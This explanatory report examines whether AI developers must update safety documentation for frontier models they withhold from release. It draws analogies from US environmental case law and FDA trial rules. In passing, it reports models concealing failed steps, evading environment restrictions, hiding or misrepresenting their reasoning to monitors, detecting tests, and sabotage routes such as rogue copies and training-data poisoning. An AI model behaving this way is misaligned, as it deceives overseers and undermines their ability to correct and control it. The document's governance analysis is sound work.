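# Duties to update safety documentation after a frontier AI model is withheld

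## What it means to withhold a model, and which documents are affected

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing systems. Before a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases one, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour and write up what they find. Sometimes the findings lead the company to withhold the model. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer has decided not to release to the general public, whatever else the developer does with it. People may keep learning about the model for months after that decision. Whether anyone must then correct the documentation depends on a mix of statutes and voluntary commitments, which companies can rewrite. Older rules on construction projects, medicines and chemical plants address a similar problem, but they don't bind AI developers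 on this point and serve only as analogies.

Suppose a developer tests a new model in March, finds that it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, cancels the release, and files the test results. Engineers keep using the model internally because it writes better code than the company's other models. In June, the logs of that work show the model concealing failed steps, which the March tests had not revealed. The decision to cancel the release still looks right, but the description of the model on file is now incomplete. The developer has no customers waiting for a corrected version and no launch date that would force it to write one.

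OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests, Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a different model, which the company had not rejected and was using internally on a limited basis. This model could work unattended for very long periods, and staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, including attempts to get around restrictions on its environment. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. If that is right, a safety file closed on the day of the release decision will probably fall out of date for any model that stays in use.

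### The documents and the events that produce them

Safety documentation includes several kinds of documents. Most are based on risk assessments, the working analyses in which a developer's specialists estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be. Managers read these assessments before making a decision, and the company often keeps them internal.

A safety case is a more ambitious document. It presents a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation have long used the method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how it would work for AI. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator. Safety cases are usually used for go/no-go decisions, especially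 the decision to deploy. Besides its objectives, arguments and evidence, a case has a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The scope matters a great deal for a withheld model, because an argument that the public can safely use a model through a filtered product does little to show that a few dozen engineers can safely run the same model with wide access to company servers. A developer that gives up a public release but keeps the model for internal work has changed the setting and needs a different argument.

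In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the safety case method. In other safety-critical industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they decommission the system. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to deploy. They acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues touch on the safety case's role beyond deployment, but the objection holds for most of the literature they survey, and Buhl and colleagues' worked example assumes a widespread release.

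A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and the developer normally publishes it when releasing the model. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company publishes a card with each model release, and it used Claude Opus 4.6, like its other frontier models, internally before releasing it. Internal use therefore begins before the public has a description of the model, even when the model is later released. If the model is withheld, the developer may never publish one.

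The Risk Report, Anthropic's periodic report on the combined risks of its models and activities, is the main document not tied to a model's release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Internal experts draft it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and the public receives a redacted version. The report must cover a model that runs only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report. The policy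 also provides for off-cycle updates, which are risk analyses that Anthropic publishes between scheduled reports when an event specified in the policy occurs.

Developers also send some documents to governments. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice give the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, a Model Report on one model's systemic risks, normally when they place that model on the market. California also requires reports on the risks of internal use. Developers usually write safety documents because they are about to release something, but California's internal-use requirement and Anthropic's reporting calendar are exceptions.

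### What can become of a withheld model

A developer that chooses not to release a model must still decide what to do with its weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. It can delete them, which ends the risk of theft and any further action by the model, provided nobody has kept a copy. Deletion does not remove what the model has already produced. If engineers used the model to write code or generate training data, its mistakes may persist in those products, so later evidence about the deleted model still matters to the people who rely on them.

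If the developer stores the weights without using them, the main risk is theft. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it for another purpose. In its policy, Anthropic treats both stolen weights and misuse of its products as routes to catastrophic harm. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends security that could withstand well-resourced attackers. New evidence about what a stored model can do therefore affects how much protection the weights need.

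Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, carries a much wider range of risks. Theft remains possible, and the model can also do harm through its own actions. In February Anthropic called the gravest version sabotage, in which a model with broad access tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do this in pursuit of dangerous goals or through an innocent mistake in a high-stakes setting. The company examined pathways including hidden weaknesses in code and a rogue copy of the model that keeps running on company computers. Employees can also misuse the model, since internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the products customers see.

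A model that does much of the work of AI researchers could also speed up AI development and bring every other danger on the list sooner. One of Anthropic's tests for this is whether the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles, plausibly because of automated research. That could happen without the company selling anything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* likewise acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

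Anthropic has confirmed at least one model in this position. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, although its staff used it heavily for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks it carried out on its own.

Some withheld models go to selected partners, as Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026, accompanied by Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The risks of internal use then spread to organisations whose monitoring the developer does not control. Part of the evidence also builds up there, and the developer may never see it unless the partners have agreed to report back.

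A developer may also build a successor from a withheld model, by training its weights further or using its output as training data, and either method can pass on a flaw. Anthropic lists deliberate poisoning of future models' training data among its sabotage pathways. Safety documents can also link models. Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 drew partly on experience with earlier models and on the new model's continuity with them. When a developer reasons this way, a problem found in a withheld predecessor weakens the documented argument for a model that customers are already using.

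The developer may also have only postponed the release. All the risks of release are then still ahead, and the particular danger is that managers later approve the launch based on the old safety documentation. These states overlap, and a model can move quickly from one to another. For example, a developer may take a model out of storage for internal work and use it to generate training data for its successor, while its public status remains "not released".

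### Evidence that arrives after the decision

Every safety document has a cut-off date. Anthropic based a pilot risk report in 2025 largely on evidence up to 20 August, the day it finished the main draft for reviewers. Its current policy allows a Risk Report to describe risks as they stood up to 30 days before publication.

New information that arrives after the company's decision may be a result from an evaluation that did not exist at the time or that nobody had time to run. It may also be an incident. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, models acting against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. Anthropic later explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the change reflected its increased uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A published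 conclusion had changed within six months.

Outside evaluators add another kind of evidence, often about the developer's reasoning rather than the model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed one part of Anthropic's February report. METR observed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees, because models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. METR drew in part on impressions of Claude Opus 4.6 from its public deployment. Outsiders have no such impressions of a model that never leaves the company, so their evaluation depends almost entirely on what the developer lets them see.

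A model can also turn out to be more capable than its file suggests even though its weights have not changed. Better prompts or better software around the model (scaffolding) may draw out abilities that earlier testers missed. Buhl and colleagues allow for this in their sample safety case, whose assumptions include a buffer for one year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding, and another for a stated amount of further training. Once improvements exceed the buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. Such a clause could work for a withheld model as well as for a product, because a change in capability triggers it.

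A developer may discover that an earlier test or safeguard was faulty, which is perhaps the most awkward finding. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. Anthropic's February assessment of sabotage relied on claims that such contamination was slight and that the model could not undermine the tests. If either claim proved false, the rating would lose support even though the model had done nothing new.

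In a similar case, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. The ai.rud.is blog analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic also retroactively revised its earlier rating of the risk. The February report was therefore incomplete when it was published. When a model is withheld, fewer people have a reason to recheck its documentation.

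A supplement is an addition to an existing assessment that covers later evidence or changes. Late evidence generally calls for one only if it is material, meaning important enough to change a conclusion in the existing document, though each set of rules words the test differently. The failures that led OpenAI to pause access to its long-running model would very likely count as material, while a slightly higher score on a familiar test probably would not.

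### Staff concerns about unreleased models

This will matter more often if companies withhold more of their strong models, and there are signs that they could. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful internal models. Her sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment. If companies did that, documents tied to release would no longer appear for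 their strongest models.

The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, but some work outside the two companies, so readers cannot tell how many have handled the models in question or check their claims about particular tests. Later accounts, such as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, repeat the Axios reporting and add no new sources from inside the companies. The reporting is decent evidence that staff are worried, but weak evidence about any one model.

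An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills reports them, neither reply addresses what happens to the safety documentation of a model that is kept internal.

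## US environmental law: a supplement is due only while action remains

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement for proposals for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement describes the project's likely effects, unavoidable harms, alternatives, and any resources it would permanently use up. Agencies normally publish a draft, answer comments, and issue a final statement before deciding. When the effects are smaller or uncertain, they write a shorter environmental assessment. Yost and Widman, in *The "Action-Forcing" Requirements of NEPA and Ongoing Actions of the Federal Government*, cite an estimate of 45,000 assessments a year against about 450 statements, counting drafts and final versions separately.

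The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) allows an agency to go ahead with a harmful project, such as a dam, once it has honestly described the damage. The Act works by making officials consider the damage before they act and by letting outsiders object while an objection can still change the decision. An outdated environmental impact statement serves neither purpose, but the Act has no express rule for when an agency must update one.

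The rule comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), read alongside regulations that a White House advisory body, the Council on Environmental Quality, issued in 1978 and has since withdrawn. A lawyer who wants to know whether an agency must supplement its statement asks these questions:

- Does any major federal action remain to be taken?
- Has the agency changed its plan, or has new information appeared?
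- Does the change or the information point to significant effects that the existing statement did not consider?
- Did the agency take a "hard look" at the evidence before reaching its conclusion?

If no action remains, the agency owes no supplement, however alarming the new evidence.

### The partly built dam at Elk Creek

Congress authorised three dams in Oregon's Rogue River basin in 1962, mainly to control floods. By 1981 the Army Corps of Engineers had finished two of them, Lost Creek and Applegate. It completed an impact statement for the third, at Elk Creek, in 1971 and a supplement in December 1980. The Rogue is a famous fishing river, so the Corps paid particular attention in the supplement to water temperature and turbidity (cloudiness from suspended matter). It used computer models, checked against measurements at Lost Creek, to predict that the new dam would have no major effect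 on fish production, though cloudier water might sometimes spoil the fishing.

A Corps engineer approved construction of the dam in 1982, and Congress funded it in 1985. That October, four Oregon non-profits sued to stop the work. About a third of the dam was complete when the Supreme Court ruled.

The plaintiffs relied on two documents that the 1980 supplement had not considered. The first was an internal memorandum from February 1985, in which two biologists at the state's fish and wildlife department warned that warmer water could cause salmon to hatch too early and die. They also suspected that the Lost Creek dam had contributed to outbreaks of fish disease. The second was a set of federal soil maps from 1982. The plaintiffs argued that these maps implied muddier water than the Corps had forecast, although the maps did not cover turbidity. The federal appeals court for the region held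 that the Corps should have written a second supplement.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling but agreed with the plaintiffs that a duty to supplement exists. NEPA aims to keep agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting the decision when it is too late to correct. Justice Stevens wrote that it would be "incongruous" for an agency to stop considering environmental harm before it had finished its work, simply because the proposal had been approved. Most of the dam was still unbuilt, so action clearly remained. The Corps would have had to write another supplement if everything in the two documents had been both new and accurate.

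However, an agency need not supplement its statement every time new information comes to light. Otherwise officials would always be waiting for the next study, which would be out of date by the time they decided. They should apply a "rule of reason", under which the need for a supplement depends on how useful the new information is to a decision that is still pending.

The plaintiffs also wanted the courts to decide for themselves whether the information was significant. The justices called this a factual dispute that required technical expertise, and held that a court may overturn an agency's refusal to supplement only if it is "arbitrary and capricious". Under that standard, judges check whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether it made a clear error of judgment. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts. Judges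 must still read the record, and an agency cannot win just by saying that it wants the matter closed.

The Corps won because it had answered the evidence in detail. In January 1986, about three months after the lawsuit began, it issued a Supplemental Information Report, which agencies use to respond to a concern when they see no need for a full supplement. The biologists had estimated that warming of one degree centigrade in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook by 60 to 80 per cent. Scientists at the same state department later lowered the estimated loss to between 30 and 40 per cent. The Corps also estimated how much the Elk Creek dam itself would warm the river, which the memorandum had not done. It expected the dam to cool the river or leave its temperature unchanged in most cases, and to warm it by at most 0.6 degrees.

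On disease, the biologists reported that an estimated 76 per cent of the autumn chinook in 1979 had died before spawning. The Corps replied that no similar outbreak had followed the closing of the Applegate dam, and that even before Lost Creek closed, salmon in the Rogue had been dying before they could spawn. The Corps also hired two independent experts, who found serious faults in the draft study behind the memorandum. The Corps's report did not mention the soil maps, but the Court accepted that the earlier turbidity studies gave the Corps enough reason not to write a supplement about them.

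The Court discounted the memorandum partly because the employees who wrote it had not promptly told the Corps of their concerns. The Corps received a copy only after the plaintiffs had sued. This part of the reasoning is harder to accept, because employees who doubt a project often write to their own managers first. Their silence towards outsiders is weak evidence that they think the problem is minor.

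### How much new evidence is enough

Courts have never settled on a precise definition of "significant". In *Acting with No Regret*, Smith and Kanatas reviewed 25 years of decisions that applied *Marsh*. Both were lawyers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which often defends itself against such claims. They found that most appeals courts ask whether the new information presents a "seriously different picture" of the environmental impact or reveals effects that nobody had analysed. That wording is hardly more precise than "significant", but in practice the courts want evidence of a severe effect.

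Judges generally do not require a supplement when the new evidence is speculative, resembles what the statement already covers, or leaves the statement's important assumptions intact. Some also excuse an agency that will study the matter in another document. According to Smith and Kanatas, the agency's response to the evidence often decides the case. Agencies are more likely to win if they keep a written record of their review, use established experts and address the evidence directly.

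A changed plan can also require a supplement. The Eighth Circuit's *Arkansas Wildlife Federation v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2005) concerned a $319 million irrigation project on which the government had already spent $71 million. After completing its impact statement, the Corps replaced miles of canals with pipelines, reduced its use of natural streams and altered several other features. Environmental groups asked for a supplement. The court held that the Corps could reasonably treat the changes as minor, partly because their overall effect on the environment seemed positive. It did not rule out that a reduction in harm could require a supplement, but said this was less likely than with an increase. It also accepted that some newly planned irrigation projects nearby were still too speculative to count as significant new information.

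### Plans and programmes that are already complete

It is easy to say that action remains on an unfinished dam, but much harder to say so of a government plan that officials adopt on one day and follow for decades.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) concerned off-road vehicles on federal land in Utah. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, had adopted plans that set out permitted uses and future priorities. Traffic had since grown, and an environmental group argued that the bureau had to consider whether the growth called for a supplement. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. He reasoned that the major federal action was the approval of a plan, which was complete once the bureau gave it. The bureau would need a new analysis if it amended or revised the plan, but not merely because it continued to manage the land.

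Yost and Widman had argued the opposite before the ruling, in an article based on a brief for former chairs and general counsels of the Council on Environmental Quality. Both had been general counsel there, and Yost had led the drafting of its regulations. They argued that a dam is finished once it is built, whereas a programme can go on producing effects that officials can still reduce. If those effects exceed the original forecast, they said, officials should have to reassess them. They replied to concerns about paperwork that an agency could build on its earlier documents and discuss only what had changed. This is still the best statement of the case for continuing duties, but the Supreme Court did not adopt it.

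The D.C. Circuit's *Western Organization of Resource Councils v. Zinke* (2018) shows how broadly the ruling applies. The Interior Department had written an impact statement for its national coal-leasing programme in 1979 and a supplement in 1985. The 1979 statement mentioned the greenhouse effect but stressed how uncertain it was and called for more research. By 2014, when two environmental groups sued, there was a vast scientific literature on climate change. The government did not dispute that its climate analysis was out of date, or that the research counted as significant new information. It still won, because the relevant action was the programme's adoption, which had ended in 1979. The department was still deciding where to sell leases and at what price, but the court held that activity under a programme does not mean its adoption is still under way.

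The coal ruling still left room to challenge new leases. Each one was a separate federal action that needed its own environmental analysis. If officials relied on the old programme-wide statement to justify a lease, opponents could argue that the statement was too outdated to support the decision. An outdated statement might therefore stay on file lawfully until an official wanted to use it. The groups could also petition for new regulations and ask a court to review a refusal.

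Both cases also dealt with an agency's own promises. One Utah plan stated that the bureau would monitor a certain area and close it "if warranted". The U.S. Supreme Court held that such statements set priorities, and that courts could not enforce them unless the plan clearly showed an intention to be bound. It added that if courts generally enforced such statements, the bureau would write much vaguer plans. In the coal case, the department had written in 1979 that it would update its environmental impact statement when conditions changed enough. The D.C. Circuit thought those words might once have created a binding duty, but the department had deleted the matching provision from its regulations in 1982.

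### Deciding not to act

Cancelling a product launch differs from approving a land-use plan because the planned action never takes place. The closest NEPA cases concern agencies that choose not to act, and the clearest is the D.C. Circuit's *Defenders of Wildlife v. Andrus* (1980). In February 1979 Alaska announced that it would shoot about 170 wolves from aircraft, roughly 60 per cent of the wolves in an area of 35,000 square miles. Many of the animals lived on federal land. The Interior Department neither stopped the hunt nor wrote an impact statement, and conservation groups sued.

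The court reasoned that Congress had required a statement for proposals to act, so an agency that decides not to act does not have to write one. It conceded that inaction can have worse environmental consequences than action. The government's failure to stop Alaska did not turn the hunt into a federal project either, because that would have required an "overt act" by the federal government, such as granting a permit or a lease. The court also warned agencies not to manipulate the timing of their proposals to delay a statement.

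In 1980 the judges contrasted the hunt with a 1973 case about the Atomic Energy Commission's breeder-reactor programme, a long-running effort to develop a new kind of nuclear reactor. The Commission had offered to write statements only for individual test facilities, but the same court required one for the whole programme, long before any commercial reactor existed. The judges explained the difference by pointing to the hundreds of millions of federal dollars and the many government employees involved in the reactor programme.

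*Does NEPA Require an Impact Statement on Inaction?*, a student note in the Michigan Law Review, objected that excluding refusals to act frustrates the Act's purposes, because some refusals have far-reaching effects. It pointed to a partial alternative in the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which treated certain failures to act as federal action but no longer exist.

### Restarting a shelved project

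When an agency revives a project it had put aside, it again has a decision to make, so it needs to check the old environmental impact statement. Two agencies developed procedures for this.

Under the Federal Highway Administration's long-standing rule, if a road project stalled for three years after the final impact statement or the last major approval, officials had to write a re-evaluation before granting any further approval. The delay was enough to require this review, even without proof that conditions had changed. If there was no such delay, a state still had to consult the agency about whether the existing document was valid before it could get a major approval.

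The Energy Department used a supplement analysis when it was unclear whether an old statement needed supplementing. Staff compared the statement with current plans and evidence, then decided whether to supplement it, write a new one or leave it alone, and the department made the analysis public. It also had to check the statements covering its large sites, such as nuclear laboratories, at least every five years, whether or not anyone had proposed a new project. The department had accepted this duty for continuing operations, which is an important exception to the pattern in the court cases.

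Both agencies revised their rules in mid-2025, so the older wording shows how such a duty can work but may not match their current procedures. Congress added a similar check to NEPA itself in 2023. An agency may rely on a programme-wide environmental document after five years only if it re-evaluates the analysis and its assumptions. Substantial new information can require further review sooner.

### The law since 2025

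The federal government has withdrawn the regulation on which many supplement cases relied. President Carter had ordered the Council on Environmental Quality to write binding rules for all agencies, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) then rescinded the rules, effective 11 April 2025. The final version, which has the same title, confirmed this on 8 January 2026. The council concluded that without the order it had no authority to issue rules that bind other agencies.

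The duty to supplement has probably survived the regulation's removal. In *Marsh* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court began with the purpose of the Act and used the regulations as support. In the Utah case, though, the Court described *Marsh* as interpreting the Act in light of the regulation. An agency could now argue that the duty is narrower without the regulation. That argument looks weak because *Marsh* relies so heavily on Congress's wish to prevent uninformed action, but the Court's wording in the Utah case gives it some support.

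Each agency's own procedures now matter much more. The law firm Pillsbury describes them as the main operating framework. According to the Council on Environmental Quality, many agencies updated theirs in the summer of 2025, including the Departments of Energy, Interior, Defense and Transportation. The Army Corps moved to delete the regulations that contained its rule on supplements, a rule the justices had quoted in the dam case. Anyone who wants to know when a particular agency must supplement a statement has to read its current procedures.

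*CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), reports that the Council on Environmental Quality issued non-binding guidance and a template for agency procedures in September 2025. Under the guidance, agencies need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", not the effects of other projects separate in time or place.

The guidance follows the Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, which concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The justices held that the agency approving the line did not have to study the effects of separate oil drilling or refining projects. The Council on Environmental Quality says the Court announced a "course correction" and told judges to give agencies "substantial deference", though the council was defending its own withdrawal of rules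 and had reason to stress those passages. The decision did not concern supplements and leaves the questions from the dam case in place, but plaintiffs will now find it even harder to overturn a refusal to supplement.

### If the action is the release

If NEPA's reasoning applied by analogy to the earlier example of the developer with the March tests and the June logs, whether the developer owed a supplement would depend on what counts as the action.

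The simplest answer is that the action was the release, which is what usually prompts a system card or safety case. In the coal case, the D.C. Circuit identified the action partly from the agency's own documents, which described it as adopting the programme. By the same method, if a document is about releasing a model, the action is the release, and no action remains once managers have cancelled it.

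A practical argument also supports this limit. Under *Marsh*, new evidence matters because of its value to a pending decision. If managers have already rejected the launch, more evidence that the model is dangerous only confirms their choice. A developer may train many models that it never sells, and having to keep a full file on each one forever would leave its safety staff less time for models that people use. The developer might also write thinner files, which is close to what the Supreme Court feared would happen to land-use plans.

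On this view, the June evidence requires no supplement. The developer would have to check the March file only if it revived the release and wanted to rely on that file. To make the check hard to skip, the developer could follow the highway agency's practice and have managers confirm that the file is still valid before they approve anything. That would address the danger that a company postpones a launch and later approves it on old evidence, but not the risks that arise while the model is in internal use.

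### If the action is the programme

On the other view, the action is the continuing programme of training and internal use. The developer has dropped part of its plan and continued the rest, much as the Corps changed its canals and went on with the irrigation project. Its staff still run the model and decide what it can reach on company servers. This is very different from the wolf hunt, in which the government stood by while someone else acted. The D.C. Circuit looked for overt acts, and the company performs them every day when it pays for computing power and assigns the work.

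The breeder-reactor case is the strongest support for this view. The court required an assessment of a whole research programme before anyone was selling its product. Research can commit an organisation to a technology and expose people to its hazards long before a launch. A frontier developer that trains a series of models, each helping to build the next, is running a similar programme.

If the duty survives on this basis, the remaining questions are fairly easy to answer. The cancelled release reduces exposure, so under the Eighth Circuit's approach it would probably not require a supplement by itself. A supplement might be needed if the company instead gave the model wider internal access than it had planned. The June logs are a stronger reason for a supplement. If the March assessment assumed that the model reports its work honestly, evidence that it conceals failures undermines an important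 assumption and could well present a "seriously different picture".

The developer would then have to examine the logs properly, but it might not have to write a supplement. If its specialists found that a faulty logging tool had produced the apparent concealment, a dated note explaining this would serve the same purpose as the Corps's information report at Elk Creek. The developer would have to address the actual incidents in the note, not just say that it had reviewed the matter and remained confident. If the concealment were real and serious, the developer would have to rewrite the affected part of its assessment before continuing the use in question.

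The coal ruling is a serious obstacle because the government won even though it was still running its programme and admitted that the analysis was obsolete. An open-ended policy that lets staff use a model is more like that programme than a half-built dam. A court reasoning in the same way would probably find no continuous duty to update, and would look for the next distinct decision. That decision might be to give the model access to new systems, send it to an outside partner or start a training run from its weights. A pilot project with a planned end would be closer to the dam, because unfinished work would remain under the original decision.

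Seven County would narrow the duty further. If the developer used the withheld model's output to train a successor, it could call the successor a separate project and leave its risks to another document. This is a poor way to divide the analysis when a flaw can pass from one model to the next, but it fits the direction in which the Supreme Court has moved the law.

Whether an update is due therefore depends largely on what the developer originally assessed. If its March document covered internal use, the action it described is continuing, and there is a good case for updating it. If the document covered only a public launch, the developer lacks an assessment of internal use, and a supplement to the launch document would not provide one. The programme view is the better guide to where the danger is, while the release view is closer to how courts have read NEPA since 2004.

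### Where the analogy fails

NEPA applies to federal agencies. A private company comes under it indirectly, when it needs a federal permit, lease or grant for a project, and even then the agency, not the company, owes the impact statement. No federal agency licenses the training of a frontier model or its use by the company's own staff, so there is ordinarily no federal action for a court to examine. Congress also did not have concealed errors in computer code in mind when it wrote NEPA. A data centre's demand for water and power fits an impact statement more naturally than a model's honesty does.

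In 1989 the Supreme Court could infer an unwritten duty to supplement because it had an Act of Congress to interpret. For most of what AI developers write, there is no such statute, only the company's own policy. The cases on agency promises suggest that loosely worded commitments are hard to enforce and that an organisation can withdraw even a firm one. But these cases are not a direct guide to corporate promises, which may be subject to contract, securities and consumer-protection law. Other regimes, such as those for medicines, attach certain duties to the product or the company, and some of those duties continue after a withdrawal.

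Secrecy may be the largest difference. River guides could challenge the Elk Creek dam because the Corps had published its predictions, and the coal plaintiffs could compare a public statement with public science. When a model stays inside a company, outsiders may not know that it exists, let alone that its logs contradict its file. Judges review an agency's decision against a written record that the other side can also read. A developer could voluntarily copy this method, with its staff deciding what is significant and its managers reviewing the decision, but outsiders could not check whether they had looked hard at anything. The Corps received the biologists' memorandum only after a lawsuit, and an engineer's memorandum about a withheld model might never reach anyone who could demand an answer.

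## Medicines, chemicals and hazardous installations: duties that outlast a cancelled product

Under US environmental law, the duty to supplement lapses when no action remains to be taken. Some other safety laws impose duties that continue after a product is dropped, because the reason for them remains. People may still be exposed to the product, like patients in a drug trial. The hazard may still be on the site, like the fuel in a reactor that has stopped generating power. Or other people may need what the company has learned, perhaps because they are about to test a similar drug. These laws are only analogies for a withheld AI model.

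### Safety reports while a drug is in trials

Acceleron Pharma scrapped an experimental cancer drug that it had tested in a phase 2 trial, a mid-stage test of whether a treatment works. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes what happened to the results. A company like Acceleron has other duties before that stage, starting when it first gives the drug to patients.

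A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States normally needs an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it then becomes the trial's sponsor. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (21 CFR 312.32) requires the sponsor to promptly review safety information from any source, including the trial, animal tests, unpublished papers and foreign regulators. The sponsor must report a potential serious risk to the FDA, and to every investigator it supplies with the drug, within 15 calendar days. It has 7 days to notify the FDA of an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. It must send follow-up information as soon as that information is available.

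A reaction is "unexpected" if the investigator brochure, which tells trial doctors about the drug's known risks, omits it or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes and a patient's liver tissue dies, the sponsor has to report it. The sponsor therefore judges new evidence against the existing document. This test would be easy to apply to the developer whose June logs showed a model concealing failed steps, because the March file did not mention concealment. The rule also covers a clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction. An equivalent rule for AI would cover a model that hid a few failures in testing and many more in use.

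The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline starts only once the sponsor has determined that the information qualifies for a report. A slow review can therefore delay the 15-day report, although the sponsor must investigate promptly. An AI developer that copied the 15-day deadline would be wise to also limit the time allowed for making that determination.

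These duties apply because people are exposed to the drug, whether or not the sponsor plans to sell it. A sponsor that has given up on approval but still treats patients under its IND must keep reporting. People are also exposed to a withheld model in internal deployment. Engineers still work with it, and partner organisations with access are in much the same position as doctors who receive a drug from its sponsor. But trial patients have agreed to take the drug and bear the harm themselves, whereas faulty code written by a model can hurt customers who have never heard of it. If anything, that is a reason to warn more people. When the weights are stored unused, nobody is exposed to the model itself, so the justification based on exposure mostly disappears.

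### Withdrawing the drug

A sponsor may withdraw an investigational new drug application (IND) at any time. Section 312.38, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Withdrawal of an IND* (1987), then requires the sponsor to notify the FDA and the investigators, end all trials under the IND, and have the remaining stocks of the drug returned or disposed of. If the sponsor withdraws for a safety reason, it must promptly explain that reason to the FDA, the investigators and the trials' ethics review boards. The section does not require this explanation from a sponsor that withdraws because the drug would not make money.

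If someone takes up the drug again, the application requirements in FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4*, an older text, also require the new applicant to name any country where it was withdrawn from testing or sale over safety or effectiveness, and to give the reasons. This serves much the same purpose as the highway agency's check on a stalled road project.

Once the sponsor has closed its IND and collected the drug stocks, there are no participating investigators left to warn. An equivalent rule for AI would have the developer tell its staff and partners why it had withheld the model, and recall any copies it had given out. The rule would require little after that if everyone had stopped using the model, but a developer can cancel a release and keep the model in daily use.

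### Publishing the results of a failed product

The duty that applied to Acceleron comes from Part 11 of Title 42, in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016). Sponsors of most drug trials beyond phase 1, the first small safety tests, must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Section 11.42(b) extends this duty to trials of products that the FDA has not approved. Congress let the NIH decide whether to include these trials, and the NIH chose to cover them whether or not anyone would seek approval, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDAAA Asked & NIH Answered* (2016).

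Under section 11.44, results are due one year after the primary completion date, when the last participant is examined or treated for the trial's main measurement. If the product has never been approved, the sponsor can delay the results by certifying that it intends to continue development and is seeking approval or may seek it later. The delay can last at most two years from the certification, so results may appear up to three years after the trial, as Applied Clinical Trials notes. A company that has already dropped the product cannot honestly certify this, so it loses the main ground for delay.

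However, the rule does not list abandonment among the events that end a postponement early, so a sponsor that certified in good faith and dropped the drug a month later could apparently wait the full two years. Sponsors can also request extensions for good cause, or a waiver in extraordinary circumstances on grounds of public health or national security.

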